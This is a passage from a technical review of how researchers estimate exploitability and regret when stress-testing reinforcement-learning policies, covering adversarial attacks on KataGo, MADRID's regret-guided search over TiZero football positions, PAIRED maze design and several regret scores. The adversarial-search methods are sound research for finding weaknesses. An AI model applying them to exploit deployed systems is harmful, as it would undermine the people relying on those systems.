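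The defences had some effect. The May 2024 network lost 56% of its games to the best attacker, while the undefended network lost 97% despite searching far more. The KataGo project announced another very strong network on 8 April 2026, and the figures in the table don't apply to it.

### What to report with an estimate

A reader can judge a low estimate only with enough information to see how hard the researchers looked. A report of approximate exploitability should state:

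- whether the figure is exploitability or NashConv, and which seats it covers
- exactly which target the responder faced, including the training checkpoint and the amount of search
- the responder's learning method, its permitted actions and what it could learn about the target's probabilities
- the training budget, the number of responders and the rule for choosing among them
- the number of evaluation games, the margin of error and whether the researchers fixed the stopping point in advance
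- the target's self-play value, and whether any responder earned less
- whether winnings were still rising when training stopped
- how much the same procedure recovered from targets with known weaknesses.

The last item matters most for a low estimate, because it is the only one that measures how much the procedure tends to miss. The wording of the conclusion also matters. Solly's results show that its exploiters won about 0.25 per round after a million training steps. Dewey and colleagues also suggest that Solly is equally difficult to exploit from every seat, but the results don't support this, because similar winnings in the three seats could also reflect similar limits in the three responders.

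Under one of Tseng and colleagues' definitions, a program is robust if training a successful attacker takes a large amount of computation, even if a perfect opponent could beat it. They thus accept part of the objection that a worst case, such as the single clever line that beats Schmid's chess program, doesn't matter if nobody can find it.

It is hard to be sure that nobody can find a policy's weakness. KataGo's went unnoticed until someone trained an attacker to look for it, and it then became much easier to exploit. Human experts can now carry out several of the attacks, and the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against a transformer-based program it had never trained against. A search method that needs less computation can also make weaknesses easier to find. Samvelyan points out that both the KataGo attack and ISMCTS-BR rely on reinforcement learning and computationally intensive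 tree search, whereas a quality-diversity search for bad scenarios needs no training.

A developer can reasonably disregard a worst case that a serious search did not find, but should then report how much computation the search used. By that standard, the December 2023 KataGo was not robust at 512 visits, because training the attacker that won 91% of the games took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

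## What does regret against a reference policy measure in a single scenario?

Regret against a reference policy is high only if the reference policy does better than the target policy from the same starting position. A search for bad starting positions has to score thousands of them, so training a new responder for each one would take far too long. Running the target policy from each position and counting its failures is quicker, but a search that rewards failure alone tends to collect positions from which every policy would fail. Regret is low at those positions because the reference policy fails there too.

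### Failures that no policy could avoid

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used mazes to demonstrate the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. One program learned to build mazes while another learned to navigate them to a goal. When the builder's reward rose as the navigator's performance fell, the builder could maximize its reward by walling off the goal. The navigator learned little from such mazes, and ended up solving mazes about as long as those solved by a navigator trained on randomly placed walls.

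In a second experiment, a program learned to push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues at first limited the pushes to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the pushes could make hopping impossible, and the robot earned no reward for the rest of training.

Regret is about zero when success is impossible, as in the earlier example of the opposing striker in front of an open goal. It is also low in easy scenarios, where the target does about as well as the best policy. Regret is therefore highest in scenarios that are difficult but possible, as Samvelyan explains.

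It isn't always obvious which failures were avoidable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched simulated flights for near-collisions between aircraft carrying ACAS X, a system then in development that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A near-collision meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In one of the three-aircraft cases, an aircraft had another below it and a third closing in from above, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether there was any good way to escape.

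### Running a second system from the same start

One way to test whether a failure was avoidable is to see whether another system avoids it. Lee and colleagues did this with a method they call differential stress testing. They ran two copies of the flight simulator, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for flights in which only ACAS X had a near-collision. The search chose random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as a pilot's decision to turn. Both copies received the same seeds, so the pilots behaved identically until the two warning systems gave different advice.

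Apart from a term that favours likely flights, the score is

F(ACAS X) − F(TCAS),

where F is a fixed reward if there is a near-collision and otherwise minus the closest distance between the aircraft. This is regret in all but name, with failures counted as positive instead of negative. The distances help the search because they give it a direction to follow before it has found any near-collision.

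Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting configurations and kept the ten highest-scoring flights from each. Only 28 of these 27,000 flights contained a near-collision, and they came from ten of the configurations. A low count is expected because ACAS X is safer overall. In the large simulation studies they cite, it had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS. The few cases they found still showed that ACAS X, which warns later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A reference can therefore expose a weakness in a policy that performs better than the reference overall.

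Dennis and colleagues applied the same idea to training. Their method, PAIRED, keeps the builder and the original navigator (the protagonist) and adds a second navigator (the antagonist). The builder's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. This is zero if neither can reach the goal, so the builder does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns to solve these, the builder has to make harder ones.

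Navigators trained this way did better in mazes they had never seen. In one difficult hand-designed maze, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for navigators trained against the failure-seeking builder and 0% for those trained on random walls. In another, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The samples were small, with five trained navigators per method and ten trials each. The experiment also tests regret as a training tool, with a reference that keeps learning, while someone who wants to diagnose a fixed policy can use references that already exist.

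### The case for counting failures

Counting failures needs no second policy, which is an advantage when the target is the only policy that can do the task. It also includes failures that every other policy would share, which still matter to the people affected. For example, a surgical robot's error harms the patient even if every other robot would have made it.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) make this distinction for programs that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They recommend judging a policy by its lowest return when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery. Worst-case regret is better for avoiding decisions that turn out much worse than the best available one. Suppose a surgical robot harms 5% of patients in one kind of operation, where no policy could do better, and 2% in another, where a better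 policy would harm nobody. An engineer looking for something to fix should start with the second kind, which has the higher regret, but a hospital deciding where to use the robot should worry more about the first, where more patients are harmed.

Whether a failure was avoidable also depends on where the scenario starts. Lee and colleagues found some near-collisions in which an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass, which left no time to react. If the scenario starts at that moment, every warning system fails and the regret is zero. But the designers could have made ACAS X intervene before the aircraft got so close, although it would then have issued more unnecessary alerts. Starting the scenario a minute earlier could reveal that choice.

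Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, score scenarios by failure rate but guard against rewarding impossible tasks. They tested robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Their quality-diversity search varied the object positions, lighting, camera angle and colours in a simulated room. It ran the policy four times in each version of the room and used the share of failures as the score, or 0 if all four attempts failed. A single success proves that the task is possible, so the target policy in effect serves as its own reference.

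They had good reason to add it, because the policies failed consistently in most rooms when they drew the room's settings uniformly from the whole permitted range. After 3,200 attempts, enough to test 800 rooms, the number of rooms with both successes and failures averaged 0, 29 and 179 for the three policies.

The safeguard has a cost, though. If a policy's true failure rate in a room is f, all four attempts fail with probability f⁴, and the expected score is

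f − f⁴.

This score is highest when the target policy fails about 63% of the time. A room where the target fails 90% of the time scores 0.24 on average, about the same as a room where it fails 25% of the time. A room where the target always fails and another policy always succeeds scores 0, even though it reveals a clear weakness. If that other policy is the reference and a success is worth 1, the target's regret in that room is 1.

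Zhao and colleagues next retrain the policy on its own successful attempts, so it makes sense to exclude rooms where it never succeeds and has nothing to imitate. Losing these rooms is more serious for diagnosis, and a reference policy recovers them only if it can do the task where the target policy can't. If every reference also fails, the estimated regret is 0 and the weakness goes undetected.

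### How MADRID searches a football pitch

Samvelyan and colleagues' method, MADRID, combines regret with a quality-diversity search. They applied it to TiZero, then the strongest program for the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football, a physics-based football simulator. TiZero had trained at large scale for 45 days. It controls a team's ten outfield players, each of whom acts on their own observations and chooses among 19 actions, such as running, passing and shooting. The simulator's built-in software controls the goalkeepers.

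A scenario consists of 42 numbers, the two coordinates of each of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play starts from there and stops after a goal or after 128 steps, whichever comes first. A full match lasts 3,000 steps. The estimated regret is again a cross-play value minus a self-play value, with a reference policy in place of the optimal one:

estimated regret(θ) = V(θ; reference, TiZero) − V(θ; TiZero, TiZero).

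The reference and TiZero each play the same team from the same position against TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 references: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots.

The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and has a separate layer for each reference, for 8,160 cells in all. The search first fills some of them with random scenarios and then runs the MAP-Elites loop described earlier. In each round, it selects a stored scenario and its reference, then adds a little random noise to the player and ball coordinates. It scores the result by playing the reference against TiZero and TiZero against itself, four times each, and averaging the difference. The new scenario then competes for the cell that matches its ball position in the same reference's layer.

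Slightly changing a position that already causes TiZero trouble is more likely to produce another troublesome position than drawing a new one at random. If the change moves the ball into a neighbouring cell, the new scenario competes for that cell, so a discovery in one part of the pitch can spread to others. Samvelyan and colleagues used CMA-ME, a refined version of MAP-Elites that adapts its random changes to favour those that have been improving the archive.

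Each MADRID run lasted 5,000 iterations and took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor. Three runs for each of the 51 references took roughly 1,300 GPU-days in total. Although MADRID trains no network, this is similar to the 1,155 GPU-days of extra training that the Go attackers needed against a defended KataGo, though the processors may not be comparable. Much of this compute comes from using so many references, and a developer could run MADRID with only a few.

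### The ways to reach a regret of 1

A team's return is 1 if it scores, 0 if nobody does and −1 if it concedes, so each game has three possible results. The regret from one cross-play game and one self-play game is the difference between the reference's return in cross-play and the self-play return of the team it replaces.

| | TiZero scores in self-play | No goal in self-play | TiZero concedes in self-play |
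|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scores in cross-play | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No goal in cross-play | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference concedes in cross-play | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Regret is 1 when the reference scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, or when the reference avoids conceding from a position where TiZero concedes. The first case suggests a missed chance, and the second a defensive failure or an own goal. A coach would treat these differently, but the search gives them the same score. If TiZero concedes in self-play and the reference also concedes from that position, the regret is 0.

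When the regret is calculated from averages over four cross-play games and four self-play games, a regret of 1 can come from a positive cross-play average, a negative self-play average, or both. The cross-play and self-play averages could be 1 and 0, 0.75 and −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5, 0.25 and −0.75, or 0 and −1. The same average can also come from different results, since a self-play average of 0 could mean four goalless games or two goals for each side.

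The regret can exceed 1 only if the reference, an older or simpler program, scores more often than it concedes and TiZero, starting from the same position, concedes more often than it scores. Samvelyan and colleagues report a scenario with an estimated regret of 1.75. Over four games each, the reference's results must then total 7 more than TiZero's, out of a possible difference of 8. Either the reference scored in all four of its games and TiZero conceded in three and drew one, or the reference scored in three and drew one while TiZero conceded in all four.

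Even a clear regret score doesn't show which TiZero team made the mistake, because TiZero is also the opponent. If the reference scores a goal where TiZero can't, TiZero may attack badly from that position, or its attack may be reasonable and its defence able to stop its own style of play but not the reference's. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a reference that always plays paper earns 0.3 because its opponent plays rock too often. A positive regret proves only that TiZero isn't a best response to itself from that position, and someone has to watch the games to find out why.

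Regret also depends on the opponent. Samvelyan gives an invented example with four environments and three opponents. In the first environment, a player's regret is 0.6 against one opponent but only 0.1 and 0.2 against the other two. In the third, it is 0.4 against all three. The third environment has higher average regret than the first, although the largest single regret is in the first. MADRID measures regret against only one opponent, TiZero itself, so TiZero could still play badly against another opponent in a position where its measured regret is low.

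### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. The average regret it found was slightly below zero, because TiZero is a little better than the references in random positions. This confirms that the references are generally weaker than TiZero and that high regret elsewhere depends on the position.

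The second baseline kept an archive like MADRID's but sampled every new scenario at random instead of mutating a stored one. It did almost as well as MADRID early on but then fell behind. So keeping the best random scenarios is enough to find many with high regret, but mutating them finds more. Only this second comparison isolates the effect of mutation, because the first baseline also lacks the archive's selection of high scores.

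In the scenarios that MADRID found, the references scored against TiZero within 128 steps about 70% of the time. Most of the other games ended without a goal. The 70% rate is striking because most of the references are weaker than TiZero, but it has the same drawback as a raw failure rate. It comes from cross-play alone, and TiZero might also have scored from some of those positions if it had played in the references' place.

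The comparison with self-play answers that objection. In about 90% of the scenarios, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. But a search had selected these scenarios for high regret, so the figure doesn't mean that TiZero is the worse player in 90% of football positions. A long enough search would probably fill an archive with bad positions for a much better program. Each score also comes from only four repetitions, so some of the entries are probably there by luck. The results do suggest that TiZero's mistakes aren't confined to one part of the game, because the search found positions with high regret all over the pitch.

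### When the estimate is a lower bound

Samvelyan and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true regret. As with exploitability, replacing the best response with a weaker policy can only make the estimate too low in expectation, so even a very weak reference policy gives a valid bound.

The bound holds only if "optimal" means a best response to the target in that scenario. If it means an equilibrium policy, the true regret of the rock-paper-scissors target is 0, and the 0.3 earned by playing paper is an overestimate.

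The reference must also be a policy that the best response is allowed to use. If the reference could see more than the target or had more actions, it might earn more than any policy with the target's limits, and the score would then measure the value of the extra information or actions along with the target's mistakes. The 48 earlier versions of TiZero meet this requirement because they have the same design as the final one. It is less certain that the built-in bots do, so a bound that relies on them assumes that other policies can see and do whatever the bots can.

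Both terms must refer to the same game. MADRID's games stop after 128 steps, so the bound applies to football played for 128 steps from the given position. A reference that shoots at once can look better than a team that builds up patiently and would have scored on step 150, even though building up patiently might have been better over a whole match.

The bound applies to expected returns, so luck in a few games can push an estimate above the true regret. Some estimates are too high even on average. To reduce noise in the builder's reward, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return over several attempts. Suppose each navigator makes four attempts, with a 1/2 chance each time of reaching the goal and scoring 1. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimate averages 15/16 − 1/2, or about 0.44, although the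 two navigators are equally good. This estimate can still be a sensible reward for the builder, because one success proves that the maze is solvable, but it is not a lower bound on regret.

### When subtracting a reference reduces noise

Scenarios differ in difficulty, so a low score in heavy traffic may reflect the traffic more than the driving. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a driving program to cope with aggressive traffic. To account for difficulty, they compare the program with a frozen reference driver, initialised from the program as it was before this training, in the same scene and under the same kind of attack.

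Let J be the program's expected return in a scene and J_ref the reference's. The variance of the regret across scenes is

Var(J_ref − J) = Var(J) + Var(J_ref) − 2 Cov(J, J_ref).

Subtracting the reference adds its variance but removes twice the covariance, which measures how far the two returns rise and fall together. The regret varies less than the raw return if

2 Cov(J, J_ref) > Var(J_ref).

When the two returns vary equally, subtracting one from the other makes the scores less variable only if their correlation is above 0.5. Suppose both returns have a standard deviation of 10 points across scenes, and so a variance of 100. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the regret is 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, and its standard deviation is about 4.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 100 + 100 − 60 = 140, which is higher than the variance of either return.

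If a scene's difficulty changes every driver's return by the same amount, d, then J = d + a and J_ref = d + b, where a and b depend on the driving. The regret is b − a, so the difficulty cancels out completely. In practice, difficulty affects some drivers more than others, so part of it usually remains in the regret.

Nie and colleagues also note that one can subtract only a fraction of the reference's return. The fraction that reduces the variance most is Cov(J, J_ref) / Var(J_ref). In the example with a correlation of 0.3, this fraction is 0.3 and reduces the variance to 91, slightly below the original 100. However, the result is no longer a difference between two policies' returns, so it can no longer be read as a lower bound on regret.

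When a program trains on a fixed set of scenes, subtracting the reference changes which scenes count as the worst, and Nie and colleagues put extra weight on those. It doesn't change which direction improves the program's average return, because the reference stays the same while the program learns. In a search for scenarios, the purpose of subtraction is to change how scenarios rank against one another, and it moves the impossible ones from the top of the list to the middle or below.

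This formula describes variation between scenes, so it doesn't show that subtraction makes any one scene's score more precise. When a tester repeats a single football scenario, its difficulty is the same every time, and the results vary only through luck within the games. If the cross-play and self-play games use independent random numbers, their covariance is zero and the variance of the regret is the sum of their variances. If those variances are equal, the standard deviation of the regret is 41% larger than that of either value alone. Subtraction can therefore make MADRID's scores fairer for comparing positions while making the measurement of each position noisier.

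Using the same random seeds for both runs, as Lee and colleagues did with their flight simulators, can also reduce this noise, as long as the runs stay similar enough for the same random events to affect both. Two runs with the same flight plans may stay similar for most of an encounter. Two football games probably diverge within a few steps, once the players run in different directions, and shared seeds would then help much less.

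A reference policy that resembles the target usually has the results most correlated with the target's, so it gives the steadiest comparison between scenarios. But it also tends to fail where the target fails, and subtracting its result then removes their shared weakness as if it were part of the scenario's difficulty.

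## How closely do practical regret estimates follow true regret?

Estimating regret from a reference policy requires a second policy and extra games. Most methods that generate training scenarios by regret need neither, because they use the policy's own predictions of how well it will do. These methods also provide the best test of regret estimates, because many of their scenarios are small mazes. A program can often compute the best possible return in a maze, or at least check that the goal is reachable, which gives true regret or a close substitute. Most of this evidence comes from a single learner without an opponent, and opponents add errors that don't occur in mazes.

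### Two scores from the policy's own predictions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function, V, alongside the policy. It predicts the return the policy will earn from its current situation. Each step then provides a check on the prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, sₜ is the situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. A positive δ means the step went better than predicted.

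Positive value loss (PVL) adds up these surprises from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, gives later surprises less weight. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the policy has ever achieved in that scenario:

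MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

Neither formula contains the best possible return, which true regret requires.

Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1 for reaching the goal on the third step, and γ and λ are both 1. A policy's value estimates before its three steps are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it then reaches the goal. The temporal-difference error is 0.2 at each step, so summing the errors from each step to the end gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. PVL is the average of these sums, 0.4. MaxMC averages the differences between R_max, which is 1, and the three value estimates, so it is also 0.4. If this policy reaches the goal every time, its true regret is 0, and both scores consist entirely of prediction error.

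The table compares this case with four others. The best policy always reaches the goal, and the scores are averages over many episodes.

| Policy reaches the goal | Predictions | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1, 1, 1 (accurate) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (too low) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the time | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (accurate) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0, 0, 0 (accurate) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
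| Never | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (too high) | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Predictions that are too low make a mastered maze look like a weakness, while predictions that are too high hide a real weakness. Accurate predictions don't help if the policy never succeeds, because it has no experience showing that success is possible. If it sometimes succeeds, as in the third row, accurate predictions make MaxMC equal to true regret. PVL is then p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest for mazes that the policy solves half the time.

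### Scores that rise with success

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot steers around walls using laser distance readings. They took their best MaxMC-trained navigator and collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly over ten bands of its success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the navigator on each map again, in ten parallel copies, and compared the average scores with its success rate, p, and with p(1 − p), which they call learnability.

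MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its values varied so much that maps the robot had already mastered scored as high as maps it could only sometimes solve.

If the robot has ever solved a map, its regret there is roughly 1 − p, where p is its success rate. A score that rises with success therefore falls as regret rises, the opposite of what a regret estimate should do. The score's lack of correlation with learnability is weaker evidence against it, because learnability also differs from regret. A map the robot solves 5% of the time has a regret of about 0.95 but a learnability below 0.05. The experiment also used only one trained navigator, and the correlation with success was slight.

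The scenarios stored during training are stronger evidence, because the two regret-guided methods mostly kept ones that their policies could already solve. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random scenarios, keeps those with the highest scores and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to the stored scenarios. Averaged over training, policies solved 84% to 85% of attempts in PLR's stored scenarios and 94% to 97% in ACCEL's, compared with 59% when Rutherford and colleagues selected scenarios directly by learnability.

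Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value predictions are poor because the robot sees so little of the map. This could produce the pattern they found. Suppose that an easy map and a hard map look the same to the robot, so it predicts 0.7 throughout both. A success then contributes 0.3 to PVL and a failure contributes nothing, so average PVL is 0.3 times the robot's success rate. This is 0.3 on a map the robot always solves and 0.03 on one it solves 10% of the time. MaxMC is 0.3 on both, and −0.7 on a map the robot has never solved.

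In this example, 0.7 may be the correct average over all the maps that look alike, so more training wouldn't necessarily improve the scores. A separate value function that received the whole map could tell these maps apart.

True regret worked much better. Rutherford and colleagues trained navigators with 1 − p as the score, using only maps they knew to be solvable. These navigators matched the ones trained on learnability, both on hand-designed maps and on their own worst maps among 10,000 randomly sampled solvable ones. No other method matched them on both tests. The same score gave poor results when the training maps included unsolvable ones, because it then measures failure rather than regret.

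This suggests that the problem lies in the estimates rather than in training on regret. But a more accurate regret score isn't always a better training signal. In XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid tasks with varied rules, training on a score approximating true regret worked less well than training on learnability. This matters less when diagnosing a fixed policy, because the aim is to find its failures whether or not it could easily learn from them.

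### When the best return is rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) test one part of the estimate more cleanly. They study goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. For example, a simulated mouse that usually finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere reveal the mistake and have high regret, but may be rare in training.

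The study compared two estimates:

oracle estimate = best possible return − current average return

sampled estimate = highest return ever achieved − current average return.

The oracle estimate takes its first term from an algorithm that solves each maze. Both estimates use returns from actual play instead of value predictions, so any difference in the results comes from the first term.

When ACCEL used the oracle estimate, the mouse remained robust in all three environments, even when only one training maze in 100,000 revealed the mistake. The sampled estimate often helped too. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, training on random mazes failed unless about 10% of them revealed the mistake, while every regret-guided method succeeded when only 1% did.

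In the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than training on random mazes. The usual mazes had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The revealing mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. With so few chests, it rarely achieved a high return by chance.

Suppose each opened chest is worth 1. In a revealing maze, the mouse always opens one chest although it could open three, so its true regret is 2 but the sampled estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. In an ordinary maze, it opens two chests half the time and three the other half, so the sampled estimate is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is correct. A search guided by these scores would keep the ordinary maze and discard the revealing one. ACCEL would then make more mazes like the ordinary one, which may explain why the bias hurt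 it more than it hurt PLR.

In a maze without random events, no achieved return can exceed the optimal return, so the sampled estimate is a lower bound on regret in expectation. It can still rank scenarios wrongly, because it may be close to true regret in one scenario and far below it in another.

### Adding a prediction error

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL leaves out part of regret. They divide the regret of a single action into the error in the value prediction, the immediate reward lost and the future value lost. PVL covers only the value error, in their account. To capture some of the future loss, they train a second network to predict what the policy will observe next, and add its average error over the episode:

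estimated regret = PVL + α × prediction error.

The argument assumes that similar situations have similar values and that the network's training loss bounds its prediction error. The value error caused by a faulty model of the environment is then at most a constant times the prediction error. Cho and colleagues conclude that adding the new term, with the right α, gives a tighter bound on the total error.

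The new term is only an upper limit on the missing error, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If the limit is 0.5 but the actual error is 0, adding 0.5 makes a correct estimate wrong. Random events also raise the prediction error, even when the policy plays perfectly. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their term becomes noisy in highly random environments.

After 10,000 training updates, TRACED solved an average of 66% of attempts on 12 unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL. PLR reached 65%, but needed 20,000 updates. The new regret term may not account for all of the improvement, because TRACED also favours scenarios whose use in training is followed by progress on other scenarios.

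Two sets of experiments had conflicting results on which part matters more. In one, removing the prediction error lowered the solve rate from 70% to 40%, while removing the preference for helpful scenarios lowered it only to 65%. In the other, the same changes lowered it to 60% and 50%, respectively. Cho and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the gain from the new regret term remains uncertain.

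### Measuring missed opportunities

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) object in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that PVL rewards scenarios where the policy does better than expected, whereas in a difficult scenario it will more often do worse. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for points where the policy was in a good position and then acted poorly.

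If the environment has no random events and V is exact, then

regret ≥ maxₙ [Rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)] − V(s₀),

where Rₙ is the discounted reward collected in the first n steps. The reasoning is that a player could repeat the actions that led to the most promising position and then continue with the existing policy. The best policy must do at least that well.

The practical score subtracts the later outcome instead of V(s₀). It also averages over starting steps and lookahead lengths. In the three-step maze, suppose the policy predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 but misses the goal. With a lookahead to the end of the episode, the score is the best prediction minus the outcome, or 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If the policy reaches the goal, the outcome is 1 and no earlier prediction was higher, so the score is 0. This corrects the error in the second row of the earlier table, where PVL and MaxMC gave a mastered maze a score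 of 0.4.

Because V is learned, the score can exceed true regret. An impossible maze that looks promising would also score 0.8. Mead and colleagues therefore give zero to any scenario the policy has never solved. This rule, like a similar one Zhao and colleagues use for robot tests, also discards scenarios that only a better policy could solve.

The next table shows average solve rates on unfamiliar scenarios after training with each score. In the second task, the policy must find a key and unlock a door. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

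| Task | Training method | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | PLR | 75% | 83% | 92% |
| Maze | ACCEL | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Maze with locked door | PLR | 3% | 29% | 84% |
| Maze with locked door | ACCEL | 45% | 72% | 90% |
| Sokoban | PLR | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Sokoban | ACCEL | 16% | 51% | 21% |

The locked door made the largest difference. Few random mazes require the key, so a good score has to identify the ones that do. PLR with either older score did worse than training on random mazes, which reached 52%. In Sokoban, however, MNA did no better than MaxMC when used with PLR, and much worse when used with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when a larger share of the solvable scenarios is difficult.

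Neither study that introduces a new score compares it directly with true regret. Solve rates after training are indirect evidence that a score tracks regret, because training with learnability, which is not a regret estimate, also produces good policies. In the plain mazes, ACCEL did about equally well with PVL and MaxMC, although the two scores measure different things. A direct comparison would be easy in such mazes, because the best possible return can be calculated from the length of the shortest path.

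### What changes with an opponent

If the opponent's policy is fixed, its moves are part of the environment and the same formulas apply. But if the opponent randomises, the outcome depends on chance, and both MaxMC and the lower bound behind MNA can be wrong even if the value predictions are exact.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, PVL and MaxMC measure luck rather than regret. The target's self-play value is 0 and its regret against a best response is 0.3. If it correctly predicts a value of 0, its average PVL is 0.31, because it wins 31% of games against its own copy. This is close to its regret only by coincidence. The equilibrium policy has a regret of 0, but its PVL is 0.33 because it wins a third of its games against a copy. PVL therefore ranks the unexploitable policy as slightly weaker. MaxMC is 1 for both policies after their first win.

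There is little direct evidence from multi-agent environments. Rutherford and colleagues trained four robots to reach their goals without colliding, and the existing regret-guided methods did no better than using random maps. They left out the comparison with true regret because it was hard to measure in that setting, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from bad estimates. In a shorter experiment in the same simulator, with three training runs per method, TRACED beat a version of PLR and roughly matched selection by learnability. The robots shared part of their reward, so these results may not apply to opponents that are trying to win.

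Samvelyan trained policies for two competitive games, laser tag and car racing, using a separate regret estimate for each combination of scenario and opponent. A value function then has to be accurate for every opponent, or its errors will affect which opponents and scenarios appear dangerous.

### Value predictions or a reference policy?

The errors of value-based scores depend on what the target policy predicts about itself, while those of a reference-based estimate depend on the reference's skill. A target that consistently misses an opportunity may predict its own poor result perfectly, so PVL doesn't detect the weakness. A reference skilled enough to take the opportunity reveals it, whatever the target predicts. Conversely, PVL or MaxMC can be high in a scenario the target has mastered because the target underestimates itself, but a reference can't do better than a target that already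 plays perfectly there, except by luck.

An estimate based on a reference policy can also miss weaknesses that the reference shares. Mead and colleagues tested PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method with two navigators, in the mazes with locked doors. Both navigators train on the same mazes, so if neither has learned to use the key, the maze builder has no incentive to require it. Policies trained this way did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

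Value-based scores are still useful when a search must evaluate many scenarios, because they need only the target's own games and its value function. But for a fixed target, a tester can replace the value predictions with average returns from actual play, as MADRID does in its football search. The main remaining bias then comes from the estimate of the best return, which is too low if no reference plays well enough. A stronger reference can bring that estimate closer to the true value, but another value-based score may not, because such scores can be too high as well as too low.

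## How does noise in the scores affect which scenarios a search keeps?

Luck affects average returns from actual play, though the target's predictions about itself do not. MADRID scores each football scenario from only four repetitions and never retests a stored scenario, so one that scored high by luck stays until a higher-scoring one replaces it.

### How an archive collects lucky scores

In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) describe this problem for quality-diversity searches in general. Chance makes some scores too high and others too low. These errors roughly cancel out over everything the search tries, but not over what it keeps, because lucky examples take cells from unlucky ones. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework* that this effect can build up, with ever luckier examples taking over a cell until its score is unrealistic.

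This breaks the lower-bound argument for regret estimates, which holds for the average estimate in one scenario but not for the highest of several. If R̂₁ to R̂ₙ are the estimates for n scenarios,

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂ₙ)] ≥ max(E[R̂₁], …, E[R̂ₙ]),

and the left side can be higher than the true regret of every scenario in the group. MADRID takes a maximum of this kind in every cell. Anyone who then picks the highest score among the 51 references for one part of the pitch takes another.

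The problem doesn't arise when scores are exactly repeatable. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, search for edits that make a correct mathematical solution wrong but raise its score from an automatic grader. They treat that score as a fixed function of the text, so the largest increase found in a cell is a lower bound on the largest possible increase in that cell.

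### An illustration with no real weakness

These numbers are illustrative, not results from MADRID. Suppose the reference and the target are equally good in every scenario that the search tries for one cell, so the true difference between them is 0. Each scores in 25% of its games and never concedes, and all games are independent.

In four games, a team scores in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them with probabilities of 81, 108, 54, 12 and 1 out of 256. For the average difference to reach 0.5, the reference must score in at least two more games than the target. The probability is

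(54 × 81 + 12 × 189 + 1 × 243) / 256² ≈ 0.105.

After 20 scenarios, the chance that at least one has reached 0.5 is 1 − (1 − 0.105)²⁰, or about 89%. More repetitions help:

| Repetitions per scenario | One scenario reaches 0.5 | At least one of 20 reaches 0.5 | Average highest score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
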